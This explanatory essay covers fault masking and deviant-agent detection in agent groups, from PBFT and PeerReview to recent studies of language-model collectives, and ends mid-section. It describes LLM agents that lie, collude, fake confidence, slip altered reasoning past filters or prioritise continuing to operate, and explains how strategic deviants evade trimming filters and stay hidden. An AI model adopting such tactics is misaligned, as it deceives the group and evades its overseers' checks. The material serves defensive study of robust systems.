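# Masking Deviant Agents or Identifying Them: Consensus, Accountable Logs, Reputation and Audit in Agent Collectives

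## Two ways for a group to deal with a deviant member

In computing, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information, acts on it and exchanges messages with others. Agents often work in groups, such as several copies of a database that must hold the same records, a team of robots, or a set of language models that check one another's answers. Sooner or later, some members of such a group will depart from their assigned behaviour, whether by error, on purpose or because they have been compromised. These members are called *deviant agents*.

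A group can protect itself from a deviant member in two ways. It can combine everyone's inputs so that a few bad ones do no harm, without finding out whose they were. Engineers call this *fault masking*. Or it can use signed records, scores of past conduct or spot checks to find out who deviated, and then exclude or penalise that member.

### Seven agents and a reservoir

In this example, seven agents, A to G, monitor a reservoir. Each has its own gauge and its own copy of a formula that converts water level to volume. Every hour, each agent sends its volume estimate to the other six, and the group must agree on one number, which an operator uses to decide whether to open or close a sluice. The gauges differ slightly, so honest estimates do too. In one hour, A to E get 408, 410, 412, 414 and 416 million litres.

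F and G are the two that may deviate. G's gauge has slipped, and G reports 425 to everybody. F instead sends 300 to A and 900 to B.

F's behaviour is a *Byzantine fault*, in which an agent may do anything, including telling different things to different peers. If F had told everyone the same lie, A and B would still have the same list of figures, but its two messages left them with different lists. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) had already shown that one faulty processor of this kind can defeat any traditional arrangement of three processors, which engineers had assumed could tolerate one fault.

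*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) draws a further distinction that matters when someone wants proof. A *commission fault* is sending something a correct agent would not send, as F did with its pair of figures. An *omission fault* is failing to send something a correct agent would send, as F would have done if it had gone quiet.

A missing message is harder to judge than a wrong one, because it may only be late. A *synchronous* system has a known upper limit on how long a message takes, so once the limit has passed, the other agents can blame the sender. An asynchronous system has no such limit. Real networks tend to lie somewhere between the two, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer defined this middle ground in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). Communication is *partially synchronous* if a limit exists but nobody knows it, or if the limit is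 known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards, such as when network congestion clears. They point out that simply choosing a deadline does not help, because if it is too short, every agent could soon count as faulty. In such a system, a missing message is at most grounds for suspicion, which the suspected agent can remove by answering.

The *fault bound*, written f, is the largest number of deviants for which a method's guarantee holds in a group of n agents. Here n is 7 and the designer allows for f = 2. It may not be possible to know f in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known number of deviants, whereas among language models one compromised agent can infect others and the number can change during operation.

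### Error, compromise or purpose

F may send two different figures because of an honest error, such as a bug that garbles outgoing messages, or because an outsider has taken it over. It may also have aims of its own, which it serves better when the sluice stays shut. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), which describes a system for keeping checkable records of what networked computers do, begins with much the same list: hardware and software fail, attackers compromise machines, and operators sometimes tamper with their own. The ulterior aim in that list belongs to a human operator, but with language-model agents it may arise in the agent itself. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a classification of the ways such agents go wrong, has an entry for an agent that puts some local objective, or simply continuing to operate, above goals it has already met and budgets it should respect.

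The other agents often cannot tell which of the three they are dealing with, because they see only F's messages. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that also had seven members, all language models answering mathematics and commonsense questions. Four were strong models, two were weaker and error-prone, and one was an adversary that always claimed full confidence. The paper's theory puts the weak models' mistakes and the adversary's manipulation in the same class because the remaining agents cannot distinguish them.

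Their model assumes this, and they did not test it. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support. It had language models play Werewolf, in which eight players try to work out by discussion and vote which two of them are secretly werewolves. In each game the researchers kept one player's role but changed its aim, so that it either tried only to survive or worked for the opposing side. The player's private reasoning changed enough for a clustering algorithm to sort most of it by aim. Its public statements changed far less, even though a saboteur in any of the village roles clearly lowered the village's chance of winning. Werewolf is a hard test because every player expects someone to lie, so members of a cooperative group might notice more.

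A peer seldom has the evidence to tell confusion from intent. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines this question in trading agents whose emails to one another sometimes contained false claims or hints of collusion. The study looked for intent in the agents' reasoning and then checked which promises they kept. Agents kept 56.9 percent of the promises they made in misaligned emails but only 31.5 percent of those in neutral ones, the opposite of what confusion alone would produce. An agent that receives a single email can see neither the sender's reasoning nor whether the sender later keeps its promises.

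Tools for diagnosing such groups have the same need. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for groups of language models, sorts compromised agents by whether the trouble came from the agent itself, a message from a compromised neighbour, or a corrupted tool. To do this, it gives a diagnosing model the suspect's memory, incoming messages and tool outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that even finding the step at which a group's work went wrong is difficult when only the agents' outputs are visible. *AgentDoG2* requires positive evidence for a diagnosis of reasoning error, so an investigator following its rules cannot infer one from the absence of any sign of attack.

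So "deviant" describes an agent's conduct, whatever its motive, and excludes agents with bad intentions that have not yet acted on them. Morio and Künnemann (2020) observe in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* that a dishonest party may behave exactly as the protocol prescribes. It follows that no method can detect every dishonest party. The cause of deviant conduct still matters for what the group does next. An engineer can fix a bug or restore a hijacked agent from a clean copy, but neither remedy will help much if F wants the sluice shut.

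### What each approach does with F's figures

Under masking, each agent sorts the seven figures and takes the middle one, without trying to identify who is wrong. A, which received 300 from F, gets 412, and B, which received 900 from F, gets 414. Averaging would have given them 398 and 484. The middle figure has three others on each side, and only two agents are deviant, so each side includes at least one correct figure and the result always stays within the range of the correct figures. This is a *memoryless rule*: it combines the current round's inputs and ignores who sent what earlier, so the agents treat F's next figure, an hour later, like any other.

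A and B still differ by two, but the operator needs one number. Full masking protocols therefore add rounds in which agents relay the messages they have received. These protocols generally need at least 3f + 1 agents to handle f deviants, so two deviants require seven agents.

*Fault detection* means finding out which agent deviated, so that others can respond. This requires more than noticing that an agent has deviated. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov give the example of two computers that each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the sum to a fourth. If the fourth computer receives 23, at least one of the other three is faulty, but it cannot determine which, or how many.

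In the reservoir group, A and B can show that F deviated by comparing the messages it sent them, provided that agents sign their messages in a way nobody can forge. Without signatures, A says that F sent 300, B says that F sent 900, F denies one or the other, and an outsider cannot know whom to believe. With signatures, the two messages are a *proof of guilt*, a set of signed messages that no correctly behaving agent could have produced. The operator can check this proof without having seen any of the traffic, but it does not correct the figure that A and B used in the meantime. A system has *accountability* if it ties actions to identities in this way and deviations leave evidence that third parties can check. *Strong Accountability for Network Storage*, by Yumerefendi and Chase, describes a storage service in which a faulty server cannot conceal its misbehaviour and any participant can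 verify the evidence against it.

A *reputation score* is a number that summarises an agent's past conduct. The group uses it to weight, select or exclude the agent. Suppose the score is the share of past hours in which an agent's figure came within 20 of the group's answer. If F had reported properly for nineteen hours, its score now drops from 1 to 0.95, which is unlikely to alarm anyone. If F keeps misreporting, its score keeps falling and its figures count for less. G, which reported 425, keeps a perfect score.

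An *audit* is a check of an agent's work or records that the group makes only some of the time. For example, once a day an agent chosen at random might read another's gauge and repeat the calculation. If F is checked this hour, the audit shows that neither 300 nor 900 follows from F's gauge. Otherwise F gets away with it, and the group has to rely on the penalty and the chance of a check being high enough to deter F.

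Many deviations don't leave evidence as clear as two contradictory signatures, so a group may have to rely on its members' opinions. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asked the language-model agents in a failed task to review their own part in it and then vote privately on which agent had caused the failure. Voting identified the responsible agent more accurately than a single outside model did in all nine combinations of model and test set. But when the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to converge on the same agent, often the wrong one.

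A verdict against an agent that behaved correctly is a *false accusation*, and it can harm the group beyond the loss of one good member. A verdict usually leads to *exclusion*, in which the others remove the agent or ignore it from then on. If they exclude F, six agents remain, including one deviant. If they exclude C by mistake, six remain, including two deviants, which is too few agents for a masking protocol that needs seven to handle two deviants.

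### Where the contrast comes from

Computer engineers have used both methods since the first electronic machines. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, recall that designers in the late 1940s and early 1950s dealt with unreliable parts by building components in triplicate and voting on their outputs, and by running diagnostics to locate failed parts. John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and others developed the theory of masking at about the same time, and in 1967 Avižienis combined masking with error detection and diagnosis under the name "fault tolerance".

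Masking on its own hides the loss of the redundant components it depends on. If one of three voting components dies, the vote still comes out right, so nobody learns of the failure until another component fails. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that practical systems generally add error detection to masking for this reason.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel later argued in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006) that many systems could use detection instead of masking, which would require only f + 1 copies rather than 3f + 1. They acknowledged that detection gives a weaker guarantee and does not help against irreversible harm, such as the deletion of every copy of an important document. In 2009 Haeberlen and Kuznetsov called the two approaches "largely complementary". That seems right about what each provides,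 but a designer with a limited budget still has to decide how much of each to use.

### Strategic deviants and hidden ones

A *strategic deviant* chooses when and how far to deviate, taking the group's defences into account. A deviation is *hard to observe* when the evidence that reaches the correct agents looks much as it would if everyone had behaved correctly. These properties are separate, so a strategic deviant's actions are not necessarily hard to observe.

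Whether a fault is strategic is separate from whether it is hidden. Suppose F reports faithfully for months, waits for a night of heavy rain and then sends 900 to all six. This is strategic, but everyone can see it. G has no plan, yet its fault is hidden. Its 425 passes for ordinary variation between gauges, and replaying its calculation would expose nothing, because G applies the right formula to a wrong height. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Catching it would require other stations in the area or a satellite image. F could be both strategic and hidden if it shaded its gauge reading by ten every hour, well within the tolerance of 20. A crashed agent that sends zero every hour is neither. The field's standard vocabulary also separates the two properties. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by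 the objective and intent behind them, and failures by whether anything signals them to the user.

These problems need different remedies. Adding a gauge at G's station helps against errors that are hard to observe, whoever causes them, but does nothing about F's timing. Checking at random hours makes it harder for F to pick a safe moment, but helps little if the checks cannot detect the fault.

How well masking and identification serve the seven agents therefore depends on whether the other agents can observe and prove the deviation, whether the deviant adapts over time, and how many agents deviate together. The median works even when the deviation can't be observed or proved, while logs, scores and audits all depend on some visible trace. A memoryless rule gives F the same opportunity every hour, whereas a record of past conduct gives F a reputation it could lose, or exploit on the night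 of heavy rain. If two more agents joined F and G, the four could move the median wherever they liked, but F's two signed figures would still prove its deviation to any correct agent that saw both.

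## The case for masking: a right result without naming anyone

Masking protects the group before any harm happens. A group that relies on catching F may have complete proof of guilt by evening, but the operator may already have released the water. The same problem arises with paying out money, and any decision that nobody can reverse needs protection beforehand.

Masking also needs very little information. It works whatever F's motive is, and the agents don't need to know who deviated, which they sometimes cannot find out. Roughgarden (2021) describes three agents, one of them deviant, that exchange messages without signatures. An honest agent may be able to work out that one of the other two is lying, but not which, because either could be framing the other. With a fourth agent, the group can agree on a value without working out who lied.

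A method that accuses nobody cannot make false accusations, which attackers can otherwise provoke. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes this weakness in two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which relied on message delays staying within known limits. An attacker could delay a correct machine's messages until the others judged it faulty and expelled it, which is generally easier than breaking into a machine.

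The "right result" here is one the correct agents could have reached without the deviants. If every gauge on the reservoir reads too high, the median will be too high.

### Why two deviants require seven agents

Suppose the seven agents vote on whether to open the sluice. A, B and C want to open it, and D and E want to keep it shut. The deviants, F and G, tell some agents "open" and others "shut". If a simple majority of four were enough, A could count four votes for opening (A, B, C and F) while D counted four for keeping it shut (D, E, F and G). The group would have made two opposite decisions, each with a valid majority.

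The remedy is to require five votes. Opening the sluice could still collect five, from A, B, C, F and G, but keeping it shut could collect only four. Two opposite decisions can never both get five votes, because any two sets of five agents in a group of seven share at least three members (5 + 5 − 7 = 3). At most two of those three are deviants, so at least one is a correct agent, and a correct agent votes only once. A set of agents large enough to decide is a *quorum*.

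Six agents could not handle two deviants in this way. F and G might never answer, so the four correct members must be able to decide on their own. But two sets of four in a group of six may share only two members, and those could be F and G. If messages from C and D to A and B were late, F and G could vote with A and B to open the sluice and with C and D to keep it shut. Each pair would then count four votes for its own decision. Requiring five votes would prevent this, but F and G could then block every decision by staying silent.

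The general rule follows from the same two requirements. The correct agents must be able to form a quorum by themselves, so the quorum size q can be at most n − f. Any two quorums must also share at least f + 1 agents, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1. Substituting the largest possible q gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 agents, a quorum is 2f + 1 of them.

Dwork and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement under partial synchrony once f reaches a third of n. The agents can't wait for the network to settle, because the time they take to decide cannot depend on that ever happening (Decentralized Thoughts, *On the impossibility of byzantine agreement*, 2019). According to Castro and Liskov, adding agents beyond 3f + 1 without raising f only means more and bigger messages.

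A free vote can still end without a quorum, for example if F and G abstain while the others split three to two. Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually known as PBFT, deals with this by having one agent, the *primary*, make a proposal that the others check. With seven agents it works as follows:

1. The primary gives a request a sequence number and sends this proposal to the other six.
2. Each agent that accepts the proposal tells all the others. A correct agent accepts only one proposal for each number.
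3. An agent that holds the proposal and four matching acceptances, which may include its own, announces that it is ready to commit.
4. An agent that holds five such announcements carries out the request and replies.

The requester trusts an answer once three agents have sent it, because at least one of the three must be correct.

The acceptances stop a deviant primary from getting different requests through under the same number. The extra round of announcements protects the decision if the primary later changes. By the time anyone acts on a request, at least three correct agents hold signed evidence that the group accepted it, and any five agents that hand over to a new primary include at least one of those three. Liskov (2010) sums up the principle in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* as "we can trust the group but not the individuals".

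PBFT does include some detection. If the primary goes quiet, or if an agent can show two contradictory proposals that the primary signed, the agents move on to the next primary. The old primary remains in the group as an ordinary member, so a mistaken suspicion causes some delay but never removes a correct agent from the group.

Masking doesn't have to slow a system much. Castro and Liskov built a file service on PBFT that ran only 3 percent slower than a standard one without copies. However, PBFT needs at least four machines to do the work of one, and because every agent sends messages to every other, the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. A slow network can delay PBFT's decisions but can't make them conflict, as long as no more than f agents are faulty.

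PBFT also makes two assumptions that are harder to meet. Agents must fail independently, so Castro and Liskov recommend giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. Agents must also be deterministic, meaning the same request in the same state always produces the same result. If they weren't, correct agents would send different answers, and there might not be three that match.

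### Trimming the extremes

Agents that measure something seldom get identical values, so instead of voting they can use a *trimmed mean*, in which each agent sorts the values, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. The median in the reservoir example is the extreme case, which drops all but the middle value.

Suppose the seven agents report the temperature of the water. The five honest reports are 9.6, 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 degrees, and the two deviants both report 100. The plain mean is 35.7. Dropping the two highest and the two lowest values leaves 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4, whose mean is 10.2.

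As with the median, the result always stays within the range of the honest reports. The deviants still have some influence, raising the result from the honest mean of 10.0 to 10.2. Their two reports were the highest, so the two reports cut from the bottom were both honest.

If the deviants report 10.4 instead, the trimmed mean is again 10.2, so the small lie does as much harm as the large one. The plain mean would have been 10.1, closer to the honest figure. Trimming therefore loses a little accuracy against small lies but protects against large ones. A deviant that knows the rule gains nothing by exaggerating, so it might as well send a figure that looks honest, and it can do so again in every later round.

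The most harm the deviants can do depends on how much the honest agents differ. If the honest reports were 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15, the same two deviants could shift the result by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.2. This matters a good deal for language models, though little for thermometers.

Trimming also helps when deviants tell different agents different things. If they send 100 to A and 0 to B, A computes 10.2 after trimming and B computes 9.8. The agents then exchange their new values and trim again. With enough agents, repeating this shrinks the gap until their values are as close as the designer requires. This is *approximate agreement*, and it is enough for tasks such as holding a temperature or keeping a formation.

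### Agents that hear only their neighbours

Robots and sensors often receive values only from agents within range. The usual method for such networks is weighted mean-subsequence-reduced filtering, or W-MSR. Among the neighbours' values that are higher than its own, each agent drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own, then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones. F is usually the assumed maximum number of deviants among any one agent's neighbours, so the whole network may contain more than F.

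*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) states that, in a suitable network, this lets the correct agents converge on a common value within the range of their starting values, whatever the deviants do. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) adds that agents need only local information, so they can converge without a map of the network.

The network must have enough links in the right places. Suppose eight agents are split into two teams of four, with F set to 1, and each agent is linked to its three teammates and one member of the other team. If one team starts at 0 and the other at 10, every agent receives one value that differs from its own, drops it as extreme and keeps its current value. The teams never agree, even though no agent has deviated.

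This network is well connected by ordinary standards, since splitting it would require removing four agents. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that good connectivity is necessary but not enough. If removing 2F agents can split a network, F deviants acting together can prevent agreement on some quantities, whatever method the others use. But networks with much higher connectivity can still fail to reach agreement under W-MSR.

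A condition called *r-robustness* rules out such stalemates. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. A network that is (2F + 1)-robust is safe for W-MSR. Among the correct agents, one group holds the highest value and another holds the lowest. In at least one of these groups, some agent has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most F of them are deviants, which leaves at least F + 1 correct neighbours with values nearer the middle. The agent drops at most F values on that side, so it keeps at least one correct value, which moves its own value inwards.

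The requirement is close to the minimum that works in general. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that for any F, some 2F-robust network fails to agree, and it treats the stronger condition as a tradeoff for a rule that agents can compute easily. Extra links add work in groups of language models because each one gives a model another message to read.

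### Groups of language models

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models could do without these rules by discussing their disagreements. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on a number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer any number. Even without deviants, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on one of their starting numbers. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 75.4 percent of runs when its instructions did not mention deviants, but in 59.1 percent when the instructions included a warning that some might be present.

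When the researchers added deviants to a group of eight honest agents, agreement became even rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. Both models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), and larger ones may do better. But a warning about deviants clearly cannot replace a rule that limits their influence.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to an even smaller model and added such a rule. Before each of the 15 honest agents saw the others' proposals, ordinary software removed the f highest and f lowest. With this filter, the agents agreed in nearly all runs, even when the researchers set f too high. When f was six and the group contained zero, two or four deviants, the agents agreed in all ten runs for each number of deviants. Without the filter, they agreed in 60, 30 and 20 percent of runs, respectively.

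The deviants were fairly easy to filter out because they were instructed to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter cuts, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated deviant could evade it by staying within the honest range. They also found that the filter added little in a dense but incomplete network, where the agents mostly agreed without it.

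Most tasks for language models don't produce numbers, so extreme values can't be trimmed. One option is to follow PBFT and have a leader propose an answer for the others to vote on. Jo (2025) objects in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that several deviant leaders in a row can cause long delays, and that a leader's mediocre answer may win enough votes even though another agent has a better one. The paper's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Several "worker" models answer the question independently, and "evaluator" models score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system then takes the geometric median of each answer's scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and picks the answer with the best result. It assumes a known limit on message delays and needs only more than half of the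 evaluators to be honest, rather than more than two thirds.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. Jo did not run those votes. The comparison instead assumes that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass, so it probably overstates DecentLLMs' advantage.

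In a test on a single question, Jo started with eight honest evaluators and added deviant ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system kept choosing a correct answer until there were seven deviants, when it switched to the bad one even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators had disagreed considerably about many of the answers, and the more they disagree, the further a large minority can move the median.

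*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) introduced CP-WBFT, which weights answers by confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. In another, a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers estimates it from the model's internal activations.

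The paper reports success with six faulty agents out of seven, far more than the quorum argument allows. But the faulty agents were mostly weaker models that made mistakes, and many of their answers were right. In the version with stated confidence, the agents in a fully connected group got 70 percent of the mathematics answers right before they exchanged anything, which would be impossible if six of the seven were always wrong. In a harder test of the activation version, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, and the group still chose correctly on all ten questions, though the researchers had picked those questions to separate strong models from weak ones. This version also requires access to every agent's activations, which a group with several owners is unlikely to have.

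In Self-Anchored Consensus, which Lee and colleagues proposed in May 2026, each agent answers the question and scores its own answer, then scores its neighbours' answers with its own model. It drops up to F of the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds. A deviant cannot raise its score by claiming to be sure, because the other agents don't use that claim.

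The researchers compared the two methods in the seven-agent groups described earlier, each with one adversary that claimed full confidence. For 30 commonsense questions, the four strong agents ran GPT-5 and the two weaker ones GPT-4o. These are the results when every agent could hear every other, as percentages of correct answers before and after the exchange:

| Method | All seven agents | Strong honest agents | Weaker honest agents |
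|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | 69.0 → 14.3 | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 69.5 → 69.5 | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 |

Under CP-WBFT, one agent with a false confidence of 1.0 ruined the answers of six others, which had mostly been right. The average for all seven agents appears to include the adversary, so the honest agents' figures are more informative.

The attack exploits a particular weakness of CP-WBFT, so the comparison mainly shows that a group shouldn't trust self-reported confidence. It is a less demanding test of Self-Anchored Consensus, because the adversary repeated a weak model's wrong answers and did not write persuasive ones to fool the scoring. The theoretical guarantee is also about scores rather than truth. In an (F + 1)-robust network, an agent scores every answer it keeps at least as high as the lowest score it gives to a reliable agent's answer. An overconfident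 agent may still give correct answers low scores and remain wrong.

In the commonsense test, the honest agents were about as accurate after six rounds as before, so the method protected them without improving them much. It used 91 model calls per question. In a harder test with three adversaries, four agents running GPT-5.6-sol began with the right answer to every problem in a mathematics competition. They ended with 93 percent right under Self-Anchored Consensus and 10 percent under CP-WBFT, so they would have done better by ignoring everyone else. Exchange between agents helped more on a large set of mathematics problems with smaller models, where the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 42 to 55 percent and the stronger agents' from 68 to 72 percent.

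### What counts as agreement when answers are free text

Two honest language models may give the same verdict in quite different words, or use similar words for reasons that conflict. PBFT requires correct agents to produce identical results, and this requirement then fails even without a deviant. In a smaller version of the problem that Liskov describes, copies of a file server would record different access times if each read its own clock, so the primary chooses the time and the others adopt it. Language models could likewise vote on a text that one agent has written, but each vote would be a judgement about quality, and honest judges may disagree.

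The simplest alternative is to agree only on a label. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, had ten agents, two of them deviant, judge whether evidence supported a climate claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Their protocol required five votes, or 2f + 1. On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Both deviants also voted "support", and the protocol's fixed tie-break rule then made the honest minority's verdict the group's decision.

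A quorum of five votes is safe in a group of seven but not in a group of ten, where two sets of five need not overlap. Xu and Ounis show that requiring a lead of three votes, one more than the deviants could supply, guarantees that any verdict the group reaches is the one most honest agents favour. With that rule, the group decided 72 percent of the claims instead of 90 percent and left the rest open. They recommend a lead of one vote, which lacks the guarantee but would have blocked this attack and let the group decide 88 percent. The verdict that most honest agents favoured still differed from the data set's label on 14 of the 50 claims, partly because some labels went beyond the evidence the agents could see.

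A vote on labels also does not protect the reasons given for them. A deviant can vote with the majority and attach an argument that the evidence does not support, and readers of the decision may rely on that argument. Xu and Ounis tried to filter out such arguments by converting each answer into a vector and accepting only answers within 0.65 radians of a central one. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. In a trial on ten claims, the group reached a decision every time, and every decision included a deviant's altered reasoning.

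The filter failed because the honest agents varied too much. Half their answers were more than 0.53 radians from the centre of the honest group, and a tenth were more than 0.99 away, while the deviants' typical distances ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. A guarantee that the result stays within the honest range is valuable when that range is narrow, as with thermometers that differ by less than a degree, but here it was so wide that it contained the attacks too.

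A simple comparison of the words in each answer caught 38 to 80 percent of the altered arguments, depending on the type of attack, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest answers. The vector method caught at most 8 percent at the same false-alarm rate. In a small trial on eight claims, a stricter output format reduced the variation among honest answers about twentyfold without bringing the deviants' answers any closer to them. A designer may therefore gain more by restricting what agents can write than by improving the filter, although a tighter format may leave out reasons that a person would want to check.

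## The case for accountable logs: proof of who deviated

Masking limits how much F's figures can affect the group's answer. An accountable log leaves the figures unchanged but preserves evidence of who sent them, so the others can act against F afterwards. Haeberlen and colleagues made the general argument for this approach in 2006 and described PeerReview, a working system based on it, in 2007.

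### Why detection needs fewer agents

Voting needs many correct agents because each vote is only one agent's word. Anyone can check a proof, so a single correct agent that finds one can convince all the others. With up to two deviant agents (f = 2), masking takes seven agents, but detection takes only three: one to do the work and two to check it. If the worker is deviant, at most one checker can be, and the other will find the evidence. In general, detection needs f + 1 agents. Deviants may even outnumber correct agents in the wider group, as long as every deviant has at least one correct agent checking it.

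Detection also lets machines postpone checking. Under PBFT, a request isn't complete until several machines have processed it, so every machine must be fast enough for the busiest hour. With detection, one machine answers immediately and the others check its work when they have time, such as at night, so each machine needs only enough capacity for the average load. The machines also don't have to exchange messages to agree on each request.

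Once the group knows which agent deviated, it can stop dealing with that agent, make new copies of the data it held, and call an operator to repair it. Identifying deviants also helps a masking system, because a repaired agent no longer counts towards f, so prompt repairs make it less likely that the number of deviants will exceed the bound.

The remaining argument is deterrence. An agent that risks exclusion has a reason not to take more than its share or suppress other members' data. If its identity is tied to a person or company, that owner may also be held responsible. Deterrence does not prevent accidental faults such as G's slipped gauge. Haeberlen and colleagues expected it to matter most where several organisations run one system together, as with the routing of internet traffic between networks. In such systems, a log also lets an organisation show its customers that someone else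 caused a failure.

### How PeerReview works

Every agent in PeerReview has a key for signing messages, tied to a unique identity. It also has a few *witnesses*, other agents that check its conduct, and these have a copy of the program it is supposed to run. Suppose C and D are F's witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. F records every message it sends or receives in a numbered log. Each entry has a *hash*, a short code computed from data in such a way that nobody can find different data with the same code. The hash of entry k is hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)), where H is the hash function, ‖ joins items together, and sₖ, tₖ and cₖ are the entry's number, type and content. Each hash depends on the one before, so altering an old entry would change every hash after it.
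2. When F sends A a message, it attaches a signed statement of the entry's number and hash, called an *authenticator*. A's acknowledgement contains an authenticator from A's own log. F can no longer drop the message from its log without contradicting its own signature. It cannot invent an incoming message either, because the entry would need the sender's authenticator.
3. A forwards F's authenticator to C and D, as does every other agent that receives one. From time to time, C takes the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered ones it holds and asks F for all the entries in between. These must form a single chain that reproduces the hash in every authenticator.
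4. C starts its own copy of F's program from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log and compares the outputs. If they differ, F did not follow the program.
5. Other agents collect the evidence from C and D and repeat the check for themselves, so they don't have to trust the witnesses.

In the reservoir group, the program sends the same estimate to all six peers. If F logged both 300 and 900, the replay in step 4 would expose it. F therefore has to keep two logs, one to account for what it told A and one for what it told B.

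### A server with two histories

The 2006 paper describes such an attack, in which a storage server accepts a file from one client, then tells a second client that it has no such file.

Suppose the server logs the file's arrival as entry 40 and signs the hash, which it must do to acknowledge the file to the first client. When the second client asks for the file, the server could log the request as entry 41 and deny having the file. But a replay would expose the server, because a correct program that had received the file would have returned it. So the server starts a second branch after entry 39, with the second client's request as entry 40. The file never arrived on this branch, so the denial is correct, and either branch would pass a replay on its own.

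The server has now signed two different hashes for entry 40. Both clients pass on the authenticators they received, and an auditor that compares them can prove the server deviated, because a correct server keeps only one log. The auditor sends both authenticators to the rest of the group. Using a different number on the second branch wouldn't hide the deviation, because the auditor would ask for the entries that connect the two signed hashes, and no single chain contains both.

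In 2007, the researchers tried a related attack on a peer-to-peer email service. One user stored an item, and another user, who was never online at the same time, asked for it. Three faulty machines held all the readily available copies and denied having them. Without PeerReview, they could have continued indefinitely, forcing the service to fetch the item from a slow archive each time. With PeerReview, the other machines exposed all three after their first false answer and restored the copies from the archive.

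### Trusted, suspected and exposed

PeerReview has three verdicts. An agent is *exposed* if there is proof that it broke the protocol. It is *suspected* if it has failed to acknowledge a message or to hand over part of its log. Otherwise it is *trusted*.

If F does not answer A, A sends F's witnesses a challenge that any correct agent could answer, such as a message to acknowledge. The witnesses forward it to F, and F remains suspected until it responds. F can avoid exposure by staying silent, but the other agents can refuse to deal with it for as long as it does.

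*Completeness*, one of the system's two guarantees, means that every correct agent will eventually suspect, and go on suspecting, any agent that never acknowledges a correct agent's message. It also means that if an agent breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct agent, every correct agent will eventually expose or permanently suspect either that agent or an accomplice. For example, if F sends an improper message only to G, and G hides it while acting on it, the group may catch G and miss F.

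*Accuracy* means that no correct agent ever exposes another correct agent, and that any suspicion of a correct agent ends once its answer gets through.

Completeness, unlike accuracy, depends on having at least one correct witness for each deviant. If C and D were both deviant, they could let F go undetected, but they could not frame E, because a proof against E would need E's signature on something a correct agent would never sign. A designer who sets f too low will therefore miss some deviants without wrongly condemning anyone. With masking, the same mistake could give the whole group a wrong answer.

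Both promises apply only to conduct that shows in messages, so a deviation that leaves no such trace escapes them.

### What the logs cost

Haeberlen and colleagues measured PeerReview in the email service, a network file server, and a video streaming system whose viewers forward the stream to one another.

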